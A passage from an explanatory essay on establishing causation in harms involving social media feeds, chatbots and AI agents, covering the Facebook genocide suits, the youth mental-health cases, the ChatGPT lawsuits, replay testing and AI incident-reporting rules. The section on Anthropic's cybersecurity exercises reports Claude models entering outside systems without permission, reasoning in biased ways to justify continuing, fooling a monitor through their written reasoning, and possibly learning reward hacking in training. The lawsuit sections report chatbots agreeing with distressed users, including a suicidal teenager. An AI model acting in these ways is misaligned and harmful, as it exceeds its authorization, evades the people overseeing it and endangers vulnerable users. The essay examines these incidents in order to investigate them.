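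Nelson also doubted that Facebook is a "product" under California law, so he thought the product liability claims would probably fail even without Section 230. That objection doesn't depend on causation either.

In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, the law professor Eric Goldman says he thinks the concurrences misunderstand publishing, since publishers have always promoted some works over others. He also points out that the suit would remain dismissed even if Congress repealed Section 230, because the trial court had dismissed it for being filed in 2021, after a two-year deadline had passed. The appeal judges did not say whether that was wrong.

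The plaintiffs asked the Ninth Circuit for a rehearing before a larger panel, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. The court does not appear to have granted it. Its trafficking decision of November 3, 2026 cited the April ruling without mentioning any rehearing.

### How close the link must be

The US Supreme Court considered the connection between platforms and a terrorist attack in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). On January 1, 2017, a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an antiterrorism law that allows suits against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to such an attack. They alleged that the Islamic State had used the platforms for years to recruit and raise money, and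 that the platforms' algorithms had recommended its posts to people likely to be interested.

The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They held that aiding an attack means consciously and culpably taking part in it, and that the companies had dealt with the Islamic State much as they dealt with everyone else. The algorithms matched any kind of content with any user likely to want it. The relatives had not alleged that the group used the platforms to plan the attack, or even that the gunman had ever used them. The court reasoned that a weaker connection between the help and the attack requires stronger evidence that the helper meant to assist.

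This standard combines causation with intent, so better evidence of causation alone would not meet it. If Twitter's logs had shown that a recommendation introduced the gunman to the Islamic State, the factual link would have been far stronger, but the company could still have argued that it never knowingly helped him. The justices left open whether a platform could be liable if it deliberately promoted a terrorist group's posts.

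*Taamneh* concerned a federal antiterrorism law, so it does not decide ordinary negligence claims, which require carelessness rather than intent. Activists' warnings to Facebook about Myanmar would be more useful in a negligence case, where they could show that the company should have foreseen the danger.

### The killing of Meareg Amare

A case in Kenya could test causation on a much smaller scale. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes the killing behind it. Meareg Amare was a chemistry professor in the Ethiopian city of Bahir Dar. In October 2021, during the war between the government and forces from the Tigray region, a viral Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front. Users called him a snake, and some commenters complained that the posts would only warn him and urged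 others to act quickly. On November 3, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from his university and shot him dead.

His son, Abrham Meareg, says he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts, some of which included his father's photograph and home address, according to the Guardian's *What could Meta’s US settlement mean around the world* (2026). He sued in December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian researcher at Amnesty International, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organization. The plaintiffs want Meta to pay £1.8 billion into two victims' funds, one for harm from ordinary posts and the other for harm from sponsored posts, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025).

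Almost all the argument so far has been about whether Kenyan judges may hear the case. In April 2025 the High Court ruled that the country's constitution allows them to, as Tech Policy Press' *How lawsuits in Kenya seek to hold Meta accountable* explains. According to Amnesty International USA, the court sent the case to the chief justice to appoint a panel of judges, and Meta asked for permission to appeal. The case had not been heard by late August 2026 and was due back in court on November 12.

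The evidence that posts contributed to this death could be much stronger than anything available for the Rohingya genocide. The posts named one man, readers called for action against him, and he was killed within weeks. If investigators could identify the killers and obtain their Facebook records, it might be possible to establish whether they had seen the posts.

The claim about the algorithm would still remain. If the killers followed the pages that posted about Meareg, a chronological feed might have shown them the same posts. The moderation claim may be easier to prove, because his son's requests give definite dates on which Facebook could have removed the posts. But the men followed him from his workplace, so they may not have needed Facebook to find him. The judges would have to decide whether the men would still have targeted him when they did if Facebook had removed the posts.

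A finding that the algorithm helped cause one death would not show how much it added to ethnic violence across Ethiopia, which is the broader claim in the case. Because the claim concerns constitutional rights, the judges could also conceivably find that Meta's handling of the posts violated those rights without deciding whether it caused the killing.

### The youth-harm cases

Lawyers have argued causation at trial in lawsuits claiming that social media damages young people's mental health. Depression and anxiety are common enough to study with samples of ordinary size. Lawyers can also show a jury one claimant's medical history and phone use, but they can't present a whole country's descent into violence that way.

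In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. California juries normally decide whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, but not necessarily the only cause. Such a verdict is a finding of specific causation, meaning that the conduct more likely than not helped cause one person's harm. It does not measure how much social media contributed to the young woman's illness, and another jury could decide differently in another person's case.

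In June, Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. This legal argument also raises a question about the baseline. If she would have watched the same videos for just as long without autoplay or an endless feed, those features made no difference. A company could test this by switching the features off for a random group of users and measuring how long they stay.

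Design and content are easier to separate in these cases than in the Rohingya case. An endless feed could keep a teenager awake until three in the morning even if it showed only harmless cooking videos, but it would need harmful content to start a riot.

CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026) reported that a New Mexico judge found Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health and to introduce safety measures. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole public is entitled to, such as health or safety. A state bringing such a claim has to connect the company with a widespread problem, but doesn't have to identify which teenagers would otherwise have been well.

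A government suing over the total harm could avoid a difficulty with individual lawsuits. In the invented country, every victim's family would lose in court even though the feed accounted for 200 of the 1,000 perpetrators, but a government could point to those 200. The New Mexico payment, however, is money to deal with a problem, not an estimate of how much of it Meta caused, so dividing the payment by the cost of teenage mental illness would not give Meta's share.

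Federal courts are handling thousands more of these lawsuits. The trial judge had ruled that Section 230 blocked some of the claims by states and school districts but let others continue, and Meta and TikTok appealed. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeals in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* because Section 230 is a defense against liability, not a right to avoid being sued. The companies can raise the defense again after a final judgment. The judges did not decide whether the companies' products harmed anyone.

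Letting the cases continue still matters for causation because it gives claimants a chance to obtain company records and question experts. The documents about Project Mercury, Meta's abandoned study of people who left Facebook, came out of this litigation. But a higher court could end many claims on legal grounds. MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reports that Meta has asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that allowed similar claims. A win for Meta would not mean that the Los Angeles jury was wrong about what made the young woman ill.

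### What the settlement leaves open

On August 26, 2026, Meta agreed to settle with 29 states, ending a trial in California. Citizen Digital's *Meta, US states agree Ksh.2 trillion settlement in landmark teen safety case* puts the payment at up to $16.7 billion, citing the court filing, while the Guardian gives $18 billion. The states had accused Meta of deliberately designing its platforms to hook young users, misleading the public about the risks, and unlawfully collecting data from children under 13, a claim that could succeed even if no child had become ill.

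A settlement does not establish causation. The states had sought $200 billion. If Meta's lawyers had put the chance of losing that much at one in ten, the expected loss would have been $20 billion. Paying $16.7 billion would then have made sense whether Meta was certain its apps had harmed nobody or knew they had harmed people.

The changes Meta agreed to make, which include time limits for young users and a block on use at night, could produce better evidence than the payment. If Meta introduces them on different dates in different places, researchers could compare teenagers' sleep and mental health before and after. But much of the relevant information may stay secret. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's comment *Meta’s 18 billion settlement*, an auditor will report on Meta's compliance, but the reports are confidential and the recommendations are not binding.

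## Investigating harms that involve chatbots and AI agents

When someone comes to harm after talking to a chatbot, finding out what they saw is often the easiest part of the investigation, because there is a record of the conversation. Investigators of feeds have struggled to find this out. An AI agent, a system that takes actions such as running programs or visiting websites, usually leaves a log of what it did. Investigators can also restart many of these systems from a recorded point. They still have difficulty establishing what the user would have done anyway, or how much a model contributed when people and other software also made mistakes.

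### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

On October 14, 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks, including mass shootings (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and private plaintiffs have filed dozens of suits. OpenAI answered that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for younger users.

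The states suing OpenAI rely on consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). A company can break such laws by misleading customers about how safe its product is, so the states might win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which a family suing over that death would usually have to prove.

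*Raine v. OpenAI*, which a California couple filed in August 2025, shows how hard it is to establish whether a chatbot caused a death. Their son Adam, who was 16, died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nobody intervened. OpenAI replied that he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

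All of these statements could be true. The transcript shows what ChatGPT wrote and when, but not what Adam would have done if it had written something else. The answer also depends on what the chatbot is compared with, as it does for feeds. Without any chatbot, he might have talked to a friend, searched the web or told nobody. With a differently designed chatbot, he might have had shorter or less intimate conversations. The 377 flagged messages are relevant to a third comparison, in which the product stays the same but someone at the company acts on the warnings.

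Counting suicides among chatbot users does little to establish whether chatbots contributed to them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the worldwide suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 a year, about 72,000 of those 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. A few dozen suicides after conversations with ChatGPT therefore can't show that it raises the rate.

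A normal death rate among a chatbot's users would not show that it caused no deaths. The chatbot could prevent some deaths by giving many distressed people the number of a crisis line and cause as many others, leaving the total unchanged.

In an individual case, the better evidence is likely to come from details such as the order of events. The claim that the chatbot caused the harm is weaker if the user wrote about a settled plan before the chatbot said anything harmful. It is stronger if a false belief first appeared in one of the chatbot's replies and the user later repeated it to relatives and acted on it. That would be close to conclusive evidence that the chatbot contributed to the delusion, although the user might have developed a different one without it.

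### What conversations can do to opinions

Experiments with ordinary users can at least show whether talking to an AI model changes minds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result matters here because giving money is an action, not just a survey answer.

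*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. For some of them, a chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, these participants' opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

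Together, these results are good evidence that a conversation with a chatbot can change what people think. They also suggest that sustained argument changes opinions more than a slant in occasional replies does. This makes it less likely that a chatbot could quietly convert its users while helping them with other things, but a shift of 1 point across a whole electorate could still decide a close vote.

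The suits, by contrast, describe people who were already distressed and who returned for weeks or months to a chatbot that agreed with them instead of arguing against them. Opinions about an economic policy are also a poor proxy for the belief that one's family is part of a conspiracy. Researchers could not ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot they expect to encourage suicide, so direct experimental evidence on the worst outcomes will probably never exist.

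### Replay testing

Researchers can test the chatbot's side of the conversation. In replay testing, they restart a system many times from a recorded situation, with and without one change, and compare how often a harmful reply appears. They need many runs because chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same conversation can produce different replies.

In an invented case, a man tells a chatbot that his neighbor is spying on him, and the chatbot agrees. The product has a memory feature that feeds details from his earlier chats into the new one. Investigators load the conversation up to that reply, then generate the reply 100 times with the memory feature on and 100 times with it off. The chatbot agrees that the neighbor is a spy in 30 of the runs with memory and 6 of the runs without it.

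*attributable fraction = (30 − 6) / 30 = 80%*

So 80% of such replies are attributable to the memory feature. There is no confounding, because nothing else differs between the two sets of runs. By Tian and Pearl's limits, the chance that the feature was necessary for the reply the man actually received is between 80% and 100%. The main uncertainty comes from the small number of runs. The 95% confidence interval for the attributable fraction is about 54% to 91%. With 1,000 runs of each kind and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 74% to 85%.

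If the man later threatens his neighbor, the replays can't show whether he would have done so anyway, because they reran only the chatbot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 12 of every 1,000 people in his position threaten a neighbor after a harmful reply, compared with 10 of every 1,000 after a harmless one. Among 100,000 such people, there would be 1,060 threats with the memory feature and 1,012 without it. The feature would account for 80% of the harmful replies but less than 5% of the threats.

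Replaying a single reply is also more reliable than replaying a long conversation. Once the chatbot gives a different answer, an investigator has to guess how the man would have responded to it. Another model can write his messages, but the result then depends on how well it imitates him.

### How Anthropic investigated its own models

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has used replays to investigate real incidents. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had entered the systems of three outside organizations without permission. Anthropic published a longer assessment in September that added a fourth incident. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to find hidden information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had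 left a connection open.

To find the incidents, Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. As Infosecurity Magazine noted, this search missed the fourth case, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts for an outside investigator. Anthropic then screened 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found nothing else as serious.

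To judge the cause, the investigators read the reasoning the models wrote while working. They also paused copies of the models partway through and asked them questions, looked for traces of particular ideas in the models' internal activity, and ran replays. Each method has weaknesses. For example, the models' answers changed with the wording of the questions.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the systems they were attacking were simulated. By September, it considered this explanation too generous. Investigators showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic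 now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

A model's account of its own reasons is therefore like a perpetrator's testimony, useful but open to doubt. It can also mislead automated monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could.

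Investigators learned more about causes from the replays. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. The investigators reran points in that incident with different information added.

| Information added to the recording | Reruns in which the model acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing an established business | 67% |
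| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the exercise's operator forbidding access | 0% |

The model's actions depended heavily on whether it had permission and hardly at all on whether the company was real. About two-thirds of the actions (46 of 69) would not have occurred if the system had displayed the notice. Many were as mild as reading a public page. The rate of more serious actions, such as changing data, fell from 21% to 2% when the notice was displayed, so its absence accounts for about 90% of them.

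With Mythos 5, by contrast, stronger evidence at one point that the target was real increased how often the model wrote that it might be real, from about 11% of reruns to 88%. The model still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, with or without the evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route.

Replays can also show when a good outcome was lucky. In another incident, an unreleased research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. When investigators reran the model from that point, it stopped in only about one in twenty runs.

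Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, which makes the configuration error a but-for cause. The choice of model was probably one too, at least in the Mythos 5 incident. At the point where that model committed to a harmful plan, it held back on the next step in about 23% of reruns, while two other Claude models held back every time. A configuration error is not always necessary for a model to take unauthorized actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorized actions.

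Anthropic could not find a single root cause in Mythos 5's training. It suspects that some training tasks rewarded models for exploiting flaws instead of doing the work. A Claude model it deliberately trained to exploit such flaws carried out a related attack in 38% of simulations, while its ordinary models never did. This shows that such training can produce the behavior, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

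Anthropic was also investigating itself. It published the full Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access to its transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. Anthropic was more open than Facebook was with anyone over Myanmar, but it chose the investigator and agreed the terms, so the inquiry's independence still depends on the company's permission.

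### What defeats a replay

Replaying a conversation requires the same model, and companies retire their models quickly. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, from ChatGPT in February 2026. Outsiders who obtained his conversations could then no longer rerun them on the product he used without OpenAI's help. A model's name may also be too general to identify the version involved. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. A conversation from that week might replay very differently on the versions before and after.

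Missing logs are just as damaging to an investigation. Besides the visible conversation, a chatbot may receive hidden instructions from the company, details from the memory feature and web search results. A replay that leaves these out tests a different situation. Under OpenAI's normal policy, conversations that a user deletes are removed from its systems within 30 days, which could be before a family knows there is anything to look for.

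For agents, the environment also changes. A company that discovers a break-in will repair the weakness, and nobody should attack the company again to see what happens. Anthropic instead had Claude imitate the responses of outside systems, and acknowledged that these imitations could make the models behave unusually. It also built full simulations of similar exercises. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of those runs, but in every such run it treated the situation as fake in some way. Treating a simulation as fake is at least partly correct, so it is hard to know how often the model would do the same thing in reality.

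Replays that start late in an incident are also a problem because the model's context includes its own earlier behavior, which it tends to continue. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the exercise's limits immediately before a harmful action, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns, compared with 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. Investigators who start from the last step could miss an earlier point where a small change would have prevented the incident.

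### The school in Minab

Rerunning a system reproduces even less of what happened when people acted on its advice. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two US cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

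The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield and proposes ways to strike (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The Pentagon has not published its review of the strike, but Bloomberg spoke to officials involved in the review, and *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes what they said.

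US databases listed the compound as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Builders had apparently finished walling the school off from the neighboring base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The old entry went into Maven, which recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated records, although it is unclear why. The specialists who work to prevent civilian casualties never reviewed the site. Their group at Central Command, which ran the operation, had shrunk from ten people to one.

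Earlier, in March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) quotes sources who said that the site had probably been on a target list compiled over decades, and that human analysts had missed the changes in satellite images. Albergotti adds that an AI system would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have turned up the school.

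These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they compare the strike with different alternatives.

| What is different | Would the school have been spared? |
|---|---|
| The analyst's note reaches the targeting database | Very probably, since military experts say an identified school would have come off the list |
| A civilian-harm specialist reviews the site | Probably, if the review included a recent image or a web search and commanders acted on it |
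| Maven checks records for signs that they are outdated | Possibly, if the check worked and somebody heeded the warning |
| No Maven, but the same target list | Unclear, since the wrong entry would remain, though staff might have attacked fewer sites or checked them more closely |
| No Maven and a slower opening assault | More likely than with the same deadline, because staff would have had more time to check |

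The outdated record is the clearest but-for cause. Maven was probably a contributing cause, because it sped up the work and some people trusted it to do checks that it did not do. Whether Maven was a but-for cause depends largely on how many targets the military would have attacked that day without it. The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Commanders wanted an overwhelming assault in any case, but Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes.

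Militaries also make such errors without AI. In 1988 the crew of a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, says such deaths often result from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this type of error (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

Some of the open questions should be easy to answer from records. The Decoder writes that Claude, which was part of Maven at the time, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets. Investigators could check logs to see what Claude contributed to the Minab file, who opened that file and for how long. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. Investigators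 could also give the updated system the data from February and see how often it flags the school. They would still have to judge whether an officer would have acted on the warning.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It may be right about fault, but software that works as designed can still contribute to a disaster. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because the United States had recklessly failed to verify the target. That conclusion does not depend on how much Maven contributed to the strike.

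The Pentagon has not let outsiders check any of this. Egypt Independent reports that, according to lawmakers, the officer leading the review submitted a first version in April and Central Command, whose strike was under investigation, has held it since. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by November 26.

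### Who has to report an incident

Existing laws on reporting AI incidents would have captured little of this. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for the disruption of critical infrastructure.

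The standard of "reasonable likelihood" is sensible, because a provider that could wait for proof might never report anything. Article 73 also protects replays, because a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes before it informs the authorities.

But the article has had little effect so far. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. General chatbots mostly fall outside the high-risk category. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

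California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers a loss of control, or a theft of a model, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk (generally more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage); and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

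A suicide after conversations with a chatbot would probably not qualify. Neither would Anthropic's incidents, since nobody was hurt and the company found no attempt at concealment. The Minab strike killed enough people to qualify, but the law excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and people made the final decision. The state also keeps the reports confidential and publishes only summaries, so outside researchers could not use the reports to study causes.

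Public databases are more open but contain less. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, both rely heavily on news reports. They are useful for finding similar cases. But if the number of entries about chatbots and suicide doubles in a year, that might reflect more deaths, more users or more journalists looking for such stories. The databases rarely include the logs needed for a replay, and they can't include harms that nobody has connected with AI.

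### An accident board for AI

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled partly on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The NTSB establishes the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes, but it does not regulate airlines. Manufacturers help gather the facts but do not write the conclusions. People have less reason to hide their mistakes from the board because it does not punish anyone and US law bars lawyers from using its conclusions in suits for damages.

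An equivalent board for AI could have demanded the logs in all three cases without waiting for a lawsuit or an invitation. It could also build skills that a court or a grieving family lacks, such as running replays and checking whether a company's simulation is realistic.

A board would find harmful conversations harder to detect than crashes. If chatbots had a billion users, it could investigate only a tiny share of the cases, so its choice of cases would affect what the public believed about AI. If it studied only deaths, it would also miss the people whom chatbots had helped. It would need population studies alongside its investigations, much as medical regulators use both case reports and trials.

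Companies would object to handing over models and trade secrets, and users might object more strongly to officials reading their most private conversations. Victims' families also have reason for concern, because if a board's conclusions could not be used in court, they might have to pay for the same investigation again. They would at least need access to the factual record.

Such a board's independence is also fragile. In 2022 the US government created a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, to investigate major hacks. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were examining a Chinese intrusion into US telephone networks. A civilian board would also probably have no authority to investigate a military strike, where outside investigators may be needed most.

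An investigation board would be most useful for harms involving agents. An incident like Anthropic's has a clear beginning, a complete log and a system that investigators can run again, so a board could often reach a firm conclusion. In a suicide involving a chatbot, it could establish why the chatbot replied as it did, but would have to leave much of the rest uncertain. It would be least useful for a slow change in a country's attitudes, because there is no single event to investigate.

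### What to record and what to keep

A board cannot recover records that were never made, but keeping every conversation forever would be dangerous because thieves or governments could get hold of them. A reasonable compromise is to delete records on a fixed schedule, but suspend deletion for everything connected with a suspected incident and store that material where only authorized investigators can read it. The failures in Myanmar and on YouTube suggest what the records should include.

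Before an incident, companies should record:

- What each person saw and how it reached them, including a chatbot's hidden instructions and memory. The largest set of YouTube viewing records from 2016 to 2019 lacks the recommendations.
- Each version of the model or ranking system, in a form that still runs. Researchers consider it impossible to recreate YouTube as it was before the changes of 2019.
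- The results of all internal tests, including those that found nothing. Nobody outside YouTube could check the figures it published about its 2019 change.
- Every warning, when it arrived and what the company did about it. A Facebook employee greatly underestimated how long reviews of reported posts took in Myanmar.

After an incident, they should keep:

- Deleted posts, accounts and conversations, with a lawful way for investigators to read them. Facebook kept copies of the Myanmar military's pages, but The Gambia spent more than three years negotiating and litigating over them.
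- The surroundings in which the system operated, such as the other posts or videos it could have chosen. The bots that copied YouTube users' histories from 2021 and 2022 had to run on the YouTube of 2023.
- A dated list of emergency changes, with measurements from before and after. Facebook turned off chaining in Myanmar in 2020, but no published figures show how much less people then watched videos like Wirathu's.
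- Whatever can connect the system's output with the people who did the harm, including their own accounts of what they had read. The main investigations of the attacks on the Rohingya never put that question to the attackers.
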